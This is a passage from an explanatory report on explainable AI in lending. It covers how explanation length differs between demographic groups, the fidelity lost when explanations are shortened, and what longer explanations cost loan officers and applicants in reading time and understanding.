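For a real model, there is no known correct explanation length to compare against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that the right explanation depends on what the model learned, which may be a shortcut people wouldn't expect. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that produced the outcomes in the data from those that influence the model's predictions. If women's repayment depends on five things but the bank's model uses only two, an explanation that lists all five correctly describes what affects repayment but not how the model predicts it.

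Recent benchmarks try to avoid this problem by using artificial data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on 5,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In its linear test, only five of the features matter, and the correct scores come from the formula that generated the data. The image paper places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its models identify about 99% of the shapes, so it assumes that they rely on the shapes rather than the background. Both papers assume that a trained model has learned the intended rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that nothing guarantees this, and pairs its artificial data with neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. This is the safest design for studying a sparsity gap, because the researcher decides how many features the model uses for each group.

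Even a benchmark of this kind has to define reliance. In the linear test of *AGOP-IxG*, a feature's correct score is its weight times its distance from the average, as a share of the total. For the two applicants with four weights of 0.5, the first applicant's shares are 87%, 4%, 4% and 4%, and the second's are 25% each. With a cutoff of 10%, the correct explanations contain one feature and four features. The gap would therefore be accurate under this definition, but an error if reliance were defined as sensitivity.

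### A procedure for checking a gap

Suppose a bank's explanations list five features for women and two for men. Once the bank has decided whether it cares about sensitivity or contribution, it could look for the cause of the difference in three steps.

1. Keep the model and the applicants fixed, and measure the gap again with other thresholds, baselines and explanation methods, and with the Gini index.
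2. Keep the applicants and the method fixed, and replace the model with a formula whose reliance is known, such as a score that gives two features equal weight for everyone.
3. Return to the bank's own model, replace the values of the features that appear only in the longer explanations, and record how far the outputs move.

The first step should include repeated runs, because LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on random samples. A bank could follow *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns radiotherapy for breast cancer. It runs both methods with five random seeds on the same predictor and patients, and draws a new set of 30 background records for SHAP each time. If sparsity varies as much between seeds as between groups, the bank does not yet have a group difference to explain. If the gap between groups changes direction when the threshold moves from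 0.1 to 0.3, the bank should not change its model because of that gap. Methods may well disagree, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* examines how practitioners deal with that. The bank should choose the method that suits its definition of reliance before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick whichever gives the smallest gap.

In the second step, any gap under the common formula comes from the method or from the applicants' data, because the formula treats everyone alike. The bank should also try a formula that uses two features for men and five for women. A method that finds no gap there isn't sensitive enough to show that the bank's model has none. Varying the correlations would help too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* does this with artificial data in which one setting controls the correlation between features and another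 controls the strength of their interactions. A bank can then see which of the two makes its method add lines to an explanation.

The third step tests the extra features by setting the last three to the baseline. For the applicant with four equal contributions of 0.25, this lowers the sum from 1.00 to 0.25, so those three features mattered. For the applicant with one large contribution, it lowers the sum only from 1.15 to 1.00. Replacing a value comes closer to measuring its contribution than adding small random noise, as Dai and colleagues do in their test of fidelity.

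*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* warns that replacing values in real data can create cases unlike any the model has seen, such as an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. The bank can reduce this risk by taking all the new values from one real applicant who is otherwise similar, and by repeating the test with several such applicants. If women's outputs barely change, the extra lines in their explanations are unnecessary and the bank can drop them. If the outputs do change, and the common formula showed no gap in the second step, the model probably relies on more features for women.

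## What shorter explanations cost in fidelity

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came closest to measuring how the loss of fidelity from shorter explanations differs between groups in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They gave everyone explanations with the same number of features, varied that number, and recorded how well the explanations matched the model in each group.

### Fidelity gaps before any shortening

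They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four datasets, without the protected attribute as an input. The models predicted whether 48,842 people in the Adult census data earn more than $50,000, whether 20,427 law students pass the bar exam, whether 21,139 intensive-care patients die, and whether 6,150 criminal defendants reoffend. They compared the sexes in the census and hospital data, five racial groups of law students, and two racial groups of defendants. They explained individual predictions with LIME and SHAP. They also fitted two surrogates that imitate the model for everyone at once, a generalised additive model (which adds up one curve per feature) and a shallow decision tree.

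Their simplest measure of fidelity, which Mhasawade and colleagues also used, is the share of people for whom the explanation and the model agree. If *F* is that share for everyone, $F_g$ the share in group *g*, and *G* the number of groups, their two measures of the fidelity gap are

$$\Delta = \max_g\,(F - F_g), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<h} |F_g - F_h|$$

The first is how far the worst-served group falls below the average, and the second is the average difference between pairs of groups. The table shows results in percentage points for the neural networks when the explanations could use every feature.

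| Data | LIME, worst group below average | LIME, between groups | Additive model, between groups | Tree, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Law school | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

With logistic regression, as in Mhasawade and colleagues' simulation, LIME's gaps were smaller, and none exceeded 2.4 points on these two measures. MIT News reported a 7% gap between racial groups in the law-school data, which is consistent with the results for the additive model and the tree but well below LIME's gap.

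Balagopalan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and tested whether the gaps were above zero. As with Veldanda's absolute differences, almost any gap between groups would pass this test, so the gap sizes in the table are more informative.

This kind of fidelity gap can arise partly because the model gives each answer at different rates for different groups. In the Adult data, the reported figures imply that the network predicts a high income for about 25% of men and 9% of women. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everybody would agree with the network for 75% of men and 91% of women, a 16-point fidelity gap even though it is equally crude for both. LIME's surrogates were much better, but their 20.6-point gap may still be partly due to the same effect.

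The worst-served group is not always the minority. With two groups, the first measure divided by the second equals the better-served group's share of the population. For LIME on the Adult data, that share is about a third, so the better-served group was the smaller one, women. Among the 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate, Balagopalan and colleagues list the majority as worst served in seven and the minority in six. In the other three, all from the law-school data, the worst-served group was neither the majority nor the minority. A bank therefore cannot assume that a uniform cap would reduce fidelity most for the smaller group.

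### What happens with fewer features

SHAP had no fidelity gap in any dataset when it used every feature. The full list of scores, added to the average output, reproduces the model's output exactly, but a shorter list may not. For the two refused applicants whose SHAP scores were compared earlier, adding only each applicant's two largest scores to the average gives a risk of 0.71 for the first, where the model's output is 0.72, and 0.50 for the second, where it is 0.70.

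Balagopalan and colleagues varied how many of the 49 features in the intensive-care data could be used to explain the neural network. They measured fidelity by AUC, which here is how well the explanation ranks patients the network predicted positive above those it predicted negative. With all 49 features, the fidelity gap between the sexes was zero for SHAP, 1.7 points for LIME, 1.8 for the additive model and 3.0 for the tree. With fewer features, a gap appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. The increases are modest, since the plot only covers gaps of up to about 5 points, and LIME's initial 1.7-point gap had a standard deviation of 1.5 across runs. The Adult data showed a similar trend, and gaps on the intensive-care data were also often larger with fewer features when fidelity was measured by accuracy.

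The pattern was less regular for the global surrogates. A tree with 15 features, for example, could have a larger gap than one with more features, but the gap did not fall steadily as features were added. This may be because a global surrogate with no features predicts the same thing for everyone, so its AUC is 0.5 in both groups and the gap is zero. The gap therefore has to rise before it can fall. A small gap may mean only that the explanations are equally bad for both groups, so a bank should look at each group's fidelity as well as the difference.

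For LIME and SHAP, the test also compares outputs only at the feature values of the person whose prediction is being explained. An explanation that listed no features and restated the model's output as a constant would get a perfect score, so SHAP's perfect score with all features is not evidence that its lists show how the model would treat a slightly different applicant.

Based on the experiment, a bank has reason to expect that explanations of equal length will differ in fidelity between groups. The experiment did not start from unequal lengths, so it does not measure how much fidelity women would lose if their explanations shrank from five features to two while men's stayed at two.

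### How a short explanation can misstate fairness

An auditor may use a surrogate to judge whether a model favours one group. The demographic parity gap, DP, is the difference between two groups' average outputs. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Write the surrogate's output for each person as the model's output plus an error, $E(x) = B(x) + \epsilon(x)$. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

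$$DP(E) - DP(B) = \bar{\epsilon}_{1} - \bar{\epsilon}_{0}$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}_1$ and $\bar{\epsilon}_0$ are the average errors in the two groups.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, partly because it penalises career breaks. A shortened surrogate that leaves out career breaks approves 60% of men and 55% of women. Its average error is zero for men and +15 percentage points for women, so an auditor who relied on it would put the gap in approval rates at 5 points instead of 20.

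Equal accuracy is not enough to prevent the problem, because the direction of the errors also matters. If a surrogate wrongly approves 10% of men and wrongly refuses 10% of women, it agrees with the model for 90% of each group but shifts the gap by 20 points in men's favour. Accuracy can also differ between groups while the gap barely changes, because errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. For the neural network on the Adult data, LIME's accuracy differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average errors differed by only 0.8.

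In the main experiments, the largest difference in average error was 4.9 points, for the tree and the neural network on the law-school data. Those surrogates could use every feature. The plots that vary the number of features show AUC and accuracy, so they don't measure how much further a shortened explanation would misstate a fairness gap.

### What better fitting recovers

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps without making explanations longer. For LIME, they used Just Train Twice, which fits the linear surrogate, gives more weight to the altered copies that the surrogate gets wrong, and fits it again. With neural networks, this reduced the AUC gap on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. The improvement was significant only for Adult, and only at the 10% level. Gaps of one or two points remained in some cases.

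For the trees, they repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not reliably narrow the gap between groups, and substantially widened it for logistic regression on the intensive-care data. Neither method significantly changed overall fidelity. A bank that needs short explanations could try refitting them before allowing more features, though nobody has shown that refitting recovers the fidelity lost by capping the number of features.

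Training the law-school network to give more equal outcomes cut the tree's accuracy gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the AUC gap rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. The new network was also much worse at its own task, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.83 for the original, though the two networks also differed in other details of training.

### From unfaithful explanations to wrong decisions

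A loss of fidelity matters to applicants if it leads to worse decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees an explanation and a prediction of whether a law student will pass the bar exam. They assumed the following chances of a correct decision.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

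The figures for faithful explanations come from an earlier user study in which people judged beer reviews with LIME's help. The figures for unfaithful explanations are guesses, based on the assumption that a poor explanation makes people doubt the model, which helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right.

The simulation kept average fidelity at 85% and moved men's and women's fidelity up to 15 points away from that average. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that unequal explanations would lead to wrong decisions for over 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools in a typical year. In comments published by SciTechDaily, Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist not involved in the study, put the difference at around one percentage point and said such small differences can add up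 to life-changing ones.

Under the assumed probabilities, the effect is small for any set of explanations. Even if every faithful explanation became unfaithful, decisions would be at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate, and there would be no loss if the model were right only about half the time. If a feature cap lowered the share of women with faithful explanations by 20 percentage points, and the bank's model was right 90% of the time, the same figures imply four or five more wrong decisions per 1,000 women. This estimate ignores any benefit from having less to read, because the simulated officer uses long and short explanations equally well.

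### How steep the trade-off is

Some loss of fidelity is unavoidable if an explanation has to cover every possible input. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma* summarises Shrisha Rao's theorem that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs. The loss may still be small in practice, because the disagreements might concern combinations of features that no applicant has, and a local explanation only has to be right about cases close to one person.

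Recent measurements show that how much fidelity a shorter explanation loses varies widely. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features on five datasets, for models that can give each case several labels. On a protein dataset, a single feature was nearly enough. One method reached its best fidelity with few features and got slightly worse as more were added. This can happen when a surrogate uses the extra features to fit noise.

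Very short explanations can also be unreliable. The same paper tests the lasso, a linear method that pushes small weights to zero. When allowed only a few features, the lasso either picked the most useful one or did barely better than chance, depending on an arbitrary setting. The paper's own method, FLEX, improved steadily as features were added, but the paper measures fidelity on the same cases FLEX was fitted to, which favours longer explanations.

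In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for the best explanation that uses at most *k* features. In their illustration, guaranteeing that an applicant would be approved requires six facts, including income, debt, credit history and time in work. Two of them, income and the ratio of debt to income, might be almost enough. If 2% of the applicants who match on those two facts are refused, the short explanation has what they call a relevance error of 0.02. The 2% figure is invented. The measure suits a bank well because it measures how often the unlisted features would change the decision.

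They also prove a limit on how bad this error can be:

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

The fidelity error is one quarter of the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's, measured over altered copies of the applicant. Outputs range from −1 to 1. A higher $\sigma$ keeps the copies closer to the applicant. At $\sigma = 1$, each feature has a 27% chance of changing, and the multiplier is 1.9 for two features and 4.8 for five. At $\sigma = 3$, the chance is 5%, and the multipliers are 1.10 and 1.28. A longer list therefore needs a lower fidelity error for the same guarantee. The formula gives only a ceiling, so the actual error may be far lower.

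In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, their method consistently had lower relevance errors than LIME under the same limit on features. So some of the fidelity that a bank loses by shortening LIME's explanations may be due to LIME itself. The bank should check whether a better method can explain decisions about women faithfully with three features before it concludes that their explanations need five.

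Training a model for sparse explanations can even raise fidelity. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes a model that learns to explain its own predictions. When its developers removed the part of the training objective that rewards sparsity, fidelity fell on several datasets. But rewarding sparsity can also make explanations useless. Without another term that keeps the model's explanations different from one another, the version trained on phishing websites gave every feature a score of zero.

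None of these results on the slope is broken down by demographic group. They suggest that a cap of two or three features could barely reduce fidelity in one application and reduce it a great deal in another. A bank would therefore have to measure the slope for its own model, separately for men and women.

### What a direct test would need

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that makes explanations equally sparse across groups and measures the loss of fidelity. Dai and colleagues warned of a substantial loss but did not test for one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* surveys over 300 publications from 2016 to 2025, and its main table of methods includes none for equalising explanation length.

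Two related studies try to equalise something else across groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) aims to reduce group differences in how well explanations of hate-speech classifiers match the words people picked out as important. *Balancing Act* (2023) deals with sparse models, which have had most of their internal weights removed to save computation, and tries to stop that removal from harming some groups more than others.

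A direct test would use one model and one set of applicants throughout, and compare four conditions.

| Condition | Rule for length | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | As long as the method makes it | Length and fidelity in each group |
| Uniform cap | At most *k* features for everyone | Fidelity lost in each group |
| Equal averages | Same average in both groups, but people can differ | Fidelity lost in each group |
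| Equal fidelity | As few features as reach a set level of fidelity | Sparsity gap that remains |

The rules can reduce fidelity by quite different amounts. Suppose one woman's decision takes one feature to explain and another's takes five. A rule requiring exactly three features each would pad the first explanation and leave the second incomplete, while a rule requiring an average of three would allow both to be complete. The researchers should compare the rules at the same overall average length, or the rule that allows the most features will look best just because it allows more. A cap may also leave part of the sparsity gap in place, so they should report length alongside fidelity.

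The equal-fidelity condition tests Dai and colleagues' warning most directly. If women's explanations need five features to reach 95% agreement with the model and men's need two, equal length would greatly reduce fidelity for women. If both groups need about two, the loss would be very small.

To see whether the cost falls unevenly, the researchers could compute each group's excess loss:

$$\text{excess}_g = \big(F_g^{\text{base}} - F_g^{\text{equal}}\big) - \big(F^{\text{base}} - F^{\text{equal}}\big)$$

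A group's excess loss is the fidelity it loses from shorter explanations beyond the average loss across all applicants. If women are half of the applicants and lose 15 points while men lose 1, the average loss is 8 points and women's excess loss is 7. Repeating the calculation with applicants randomly assigned to two groups would show how large an excess arises by chance.

The fidelity measure has to avoid the weakness in the tests of LIME and SHAP above. Researchers could apply the replacement test described earlier to the unlisted features and count how often the decision changes. They should also report the average signed error in each group, because a cap that reduces accuracy equally in both groups can still hide or exaggerate a difference in approval rates.

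## What longer explanations cost their readers

A bank needs to know what readers gain from a shorter list as well as how much fidelity the list loses. The case for equalising explanation length depends on how much less carefully a loan officer reads a five-line explanation than a two-line one. Experiments show that longer explanations take people more time. The evidence that they also make people less accurate is weaker and depends on the task.

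### Cognitive load and the feature count

Cognitive load is the mental effort of reading and using an explanation. It should rise with length because working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, is limited. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in it at once. An item can be a single letter or a familiar group of letters, known as a chunk. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

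A feature count is only a rough guide to mental load. A loan officer may think of income, savings and debt as one chunk, while an applicant may need more effort to understand the single term "revolving utilisation" (the share of a credit limit in use) than all three. Readers can also look back at the letter instead of memorising every line, so Miller's number doesn't justify a cap of seven features. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which is about explanations that show typical cases from a table of data, calls for experiments with people to find a comparable limit for that format.

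Reading time also depends on how each feature is displayed. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) timed 305 people while they studied and memorised charts of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 features. Some features appeared as bars and others as line graphs. Each extra bar increased reading time by about 5%, if their formula uses natural logarithms. The average curved line, which had three or four rising or falling segments, increased it by nearly as much as three bars. The numbers of bars and segments, together with the readers' age and recall, explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

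### What each extra line costs

Lage and colleagues tested explanation length most directly. They built on *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which asked people only to check whether a recommendation agreed with an explanation. Lage and colleagues also asked people to work out a suitable recommendation themselves, and to say whether a change in the input would change the verdict on a recommendation.

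The researchers invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a set of rules. One rule, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was grumpy and it was raining. Two of the six experiments varied the length of the explanation, which had 2, 5 or 10 rules, each on its own line, and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's recommendation. The other four varied the number of newly defined concepts or how often the same conditions recurred.

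The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, of whom 128 were in the two experiments on length. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and six who spent more than five minutes on a single question. The table shows the estimated effect of each addition on response time and on perceived difficulty, which people rated from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Addition | Seconds, medicines | Seconds, meals | Difficulty, medicines | Difficulty, meals |
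|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One term in each recommendation | 2.35 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One newly defined concept | 6.04 | 5.88 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.90 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The effect of new concepts on time is the best supported, since it remains significant in both settings after correction for multiple tests. Repetition does not significantly affect time in either setting. The paper's text reports that the number of lines significantly affects time only for meals, but the p-values in its table suggest that the effect is significant for medicines instead.

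None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy after correction, and the estimated effects of extra lines were slightly positive. For meals, at the low end of the 95% confidence interval implied by the reported p-value, three extra lines would lower accuracy from 90% to about 88.5%. The clearest hint of a loss came from the medical setting, where each extra term in a recommendation reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 13% (p = 0.011 before correction).

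These findings apply to careful readers with enough time. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which they think is why the effect of complexity appeared in response times. In their pilot studies, time limits greatly reduced accuracy because people guessed as time ran out. The researchers also excluded more than half of the participants, probably including many who would have struggled most with a long explanation.

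The task people had to do with an explanation mattered more than the explanation's length. In the length experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed input than to work out a recommendation, as much time as 14 to 18 extra lines would add. They also got the questions about a changed input wrong more often. If applicants need to know what would change a decision, a bank may help them more by telling them directly than by shortening a list of features and leaving them to work it out.

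In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people each decided eight loan requests, with different kinds of AI assistance or none. Feature-based explanations did not make participants more accurate than the other kinds of assistance did. Counterfactual explanations reduced cognitive load, particularly when the AI's prediction was correct, even though participants found them less understandable.

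### Predicting a model and spotting its mistakes

Testing whether people can follow a set of rules is easier than testing whether they understand a model well enough to know when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this kind of understanding, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. Only some people could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

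People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Most people would have done better if they had simply followed the model.

Participants who saw all eight weights had the most trouble guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were less accurate than those of the other groups who had a model. The researchers had not registered this as a hypothesis and noticed it only after the experiments, but it appeared in both of the first two. It is the best evidence that a longer list can reduce accuracy as well as speed. However, the list described the whole model instead of explaining one prediction, and every group could see all eight facts about each apartment.

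Seeing the model's weights affected whether people caught its mistakes, but the number of features did not have a strong effect. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, and in the first two experiments people who saw the weights corrected this less than people who did not. The difference essentially disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms, and it was absent when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. A bank that worries about missed errors could therefore flag unusual files, or ask officers for their own view first, without removing any features.

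Shorter explanations can also leave readers understanding a system less well. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations that varied in completeness (how much of the system they described) and soundness (how accurate each part was). Three of the four people who received explanations high in both scored among the top four for understanding the system, although the researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people.

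One version explained each song choice with a simplified model that used a single feature. The three participants who trusted their explanations least all received this version, and one person in that group could not see why the system kept returning to loudness. The study's seventeen participants were too few to establish general rules, and they had up to two hours to think about music they might enjoy. Still, their reactions suggest that a very short explanation can look wrong to its reader.

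Abdul and colleagues found that the best length depends on the question. In their main study, 398 people saw a sparse bar chart, a full set of line graphs or a mixture of the two. People read the bar chart faster than the line graphs and remembered it better, but they did worst with it on questions about how a change in one feature would affect the price. The mixture took no longer to read than the bar chart, and people answered these questions better with it. The explanations differed in format as well as length, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of dropping features.

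### Confidence without better judgment

Longer explanations may also make readers more confident than they should be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. In the part that varied length, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or a bare answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

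People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare answer, where guessing would give 50%. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one. The models used, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are far behind those of late 2026, but the result is about how readers respond to extra text, which may have changed less.

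Several later studies found a similar pattern when they added explanations, though they did not vary the explanations' length. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised the confidence of 28 people from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the accuracy of their predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), confidence rose after people saw an explanation, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that prose explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, with no significant change in accuracy.

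The effect does not always appear. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.70 or 5.78 with one, depending on the type of explanation.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without examining them closely. If longer lists of features have the same effect, loan officers may trust the bank's refusals of women more than its refusals of men, and overrule fewer of the mistaken refusals of women. But the apartment experiments suggest the opposite for lists of numbers, because people who saw eight weights followed the model less closely than the others did. A bank could test the effect on its own officers by comparing how often they overrule mistaken refusals with long and short explanations.

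### When a few seconds matter

At the rates that Lage and colleagues measured, a five-line explanation takes 3 to 3.5 seconds longer to read than a two-line one. That may be too low for a list of features, because every line is about the applicant and readers can't skip it as they can a rule that does not apply. The time for an extra term in a recommendation may be a better guide, since people had to read every term. At that rate, three more features would take 5 to 7 seconds. If all three were unfamiliar enough to count as new concepts, they would take about 18 seconds.

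An officer who reads 100 women's files would need an extra 5 or 6 minutes a day at the lowest rate, 8 to 12 at the middle rate and 30 at the highest. These figures are extrapolated from rules about aliens, so they show only the likely scale. An officer who can work half an hour longer, or handle fewer files, may lose no accuracy.

Extra reading time matters much more under a fixed time limit. If a bank allows ten seconds per explanation, reading three more features could take more than half of that. The pilot studies suggest that officers would then start to guess, and would guess more often with women's files. Emergency triage carries the same risk, with less chance to correct a mistake later.

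Checking an explanation often takes longer than reading it. Comparing a figure in a file with a bank statement, for example, probably takes far longer than reading a line about it. If an officer runs out of time for these checks, giving the officer more time for files with long explanations would help women more than a cap on length that hides the unchecked entries.

Applicants are in a different position, because they usually read one letter about a decision that matters to them. Spending a few more seconds on it matters far less than getting an explanation they can't use. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who started Abdul and colleagues' main study passed its screening test on reading charts, and the researchers concluded that most lay users are not qualified to interpret model explanations effectively. An applicant who would have understood five plain sentences may not understand a chart with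 two bars.

### Layouts that keep every feature

Dropping features is only one way to make an explanation easier to read. *Incremental XAI* (2024) calls it the most common way to reduce cognitive load, but notes that it limits what an explanation can express. In Lage and colleagues' pilot studies, the placement and colour of the text and the choice between rules and paragraphs all affected speed and accuracy. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer care, reports that concise, visually clear explanations focused on relevant information had the most potential to reduce mental load. Concision is only one of those qualities, so a bank might get much of the benefit by improving the others. Adding explanations also does not always increase load. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people reported no increase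 in overall task load when they received explanations, and rated their mental demand lower.

Listing the features in order of importance doesn't reduce the explanation's fidelity, and a reader who stops early misses the least important ones. This helps most when a few features dominate. In the earlier example, an officer who stops after two lines has read everything that matters about a member of group A but less than half of what matters about a member of group B. Ordering therefore can't make up for a real difference in how the model works for the two groups.

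Grouping related features can turn several items into one chunk. A bank could list income, savings and existing debt under "your finances", and time at the current address under "your housing". The headings should be familiar. In a study by Lage and colleagues, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when an explanation named a combination of conditions once and then referred to it by name than when it gave the conditions in full. The researchers had expected the names to save time. A label such as "stability index" could make a letter shorter but slower to read, because applicants would first have to learn what it means.

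A third layout shows a short list first and the rest on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until users ask for them, and Kulesza and colleagues suggest offering abstract details in a separate layer. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations that people saw all at once or opened step by step. People who opened the details step by step took in much more than those who read summaries, and reported similar cognitive load. Showing all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing a summary.

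The bank could show everyone three features on the first screen and put the complete list one click away. Letters could give the three main reasons on the first page and the others on the second, which would keep the main explanation concise, as the law requires. The first screen should show how many features remain and how much they matter, or readers may take it for the whole explanation. Kulesza and colleagues found that every participant at some point assumed the system had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though a complete list of its inputs was available.

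Layering puts the extra features on a second screen, so the sparsity gap does harm only if officers need those features and don't open them. If three features fully explain men's refusals but only partly explain women's, a hurried officer who never opens the second screen will understand the men's decisions better. The bank should therefore record how often officers open the full list for each group, and show the full list automatically whenever the hidden features could reverse the decision.

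### Equal understanding as the target

If the purpose of equal length is to make explanations equally usable, a bank could aim for that directly. Suppose it asks officers questions about real files, such as which decision the model would make if one entry changed, or whether the file contains an error. If $s(r, x)$ is 1 when reader *r* answers a question about applicant *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, the gap in understanding is

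$$\Delta_U = E[s(r, x) \mid x \in \text{group }1] - E[s(r, x) \mid x \in \text{group }0]$$

This target can justify leaving a sparsity gap in place. If officers answer 90% of questions correctly about both men and women, the three extra lines in women's explanations do no measurable harm. The target can also reveal a problem that a feature count would miss, such as when both groups' explanations list three features but women's contain more unfamiliar terms.

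The questions have to test what readers can do. Studies of language models show that confidence is a poor substitute for this, and comfort is too. The readers in *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* preferred summaries because they felt comfortable with them, but that did not show that the summaries were adequate.

Equal understanding is harder to measure than equal sparsity. A computer can count the features in every explanation, but testing readers takes people and time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in correct answers, the bank would need about 700 answers per group, or 20 from each of 35 officers. It would need more if some officers are much better than others. A bank could also make understanding equal by worsening the explanations for the better-understood group. A minimum standard for both groups, such as 85% correct, avoids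 this, and the bank could improve the explanations for whichever group falls below it.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured readers' performance separately by the group that the explanations describe. The main experiments on explanation length could not have done this because they were about aliens, apartments and songs. Marusich and colleagues used records of real people, from census and school data, but their main analyses compared styles of explanation and the two datasets. Balagopalan and colleagues compared decisions about men and women, but a simulated admissions officer made those decisions.

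A bank could run the missing experiment with its own officers. Each officer would read explanations of decisions about men and women, some with two features and some with five, and look for errors that the researchers had planted. The researchers should show each file to some officers as a man's and to others as a woman's, changing nothing else, so they can tell whether officers miss more errors in women's files because the explanations are longer or because they read files about women differently. Half of the officers should work under the bank's normal time limits and half without any, since a sparsity gap may do harm only when officers are rushed.

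When applicants read their own letters, the groups may also differ in education, first language or experience with credit. The bank could separate the effect of the letter from that of the reader by randomly assigning women's and men's letters to readers of both sexes. If women understand women's and men's letters alike less well than men do, perhaps because more of them are first-time borrowers, making all letters the same length will not help them. They may understand more from a longer letter with an extra sentence that explains a term.
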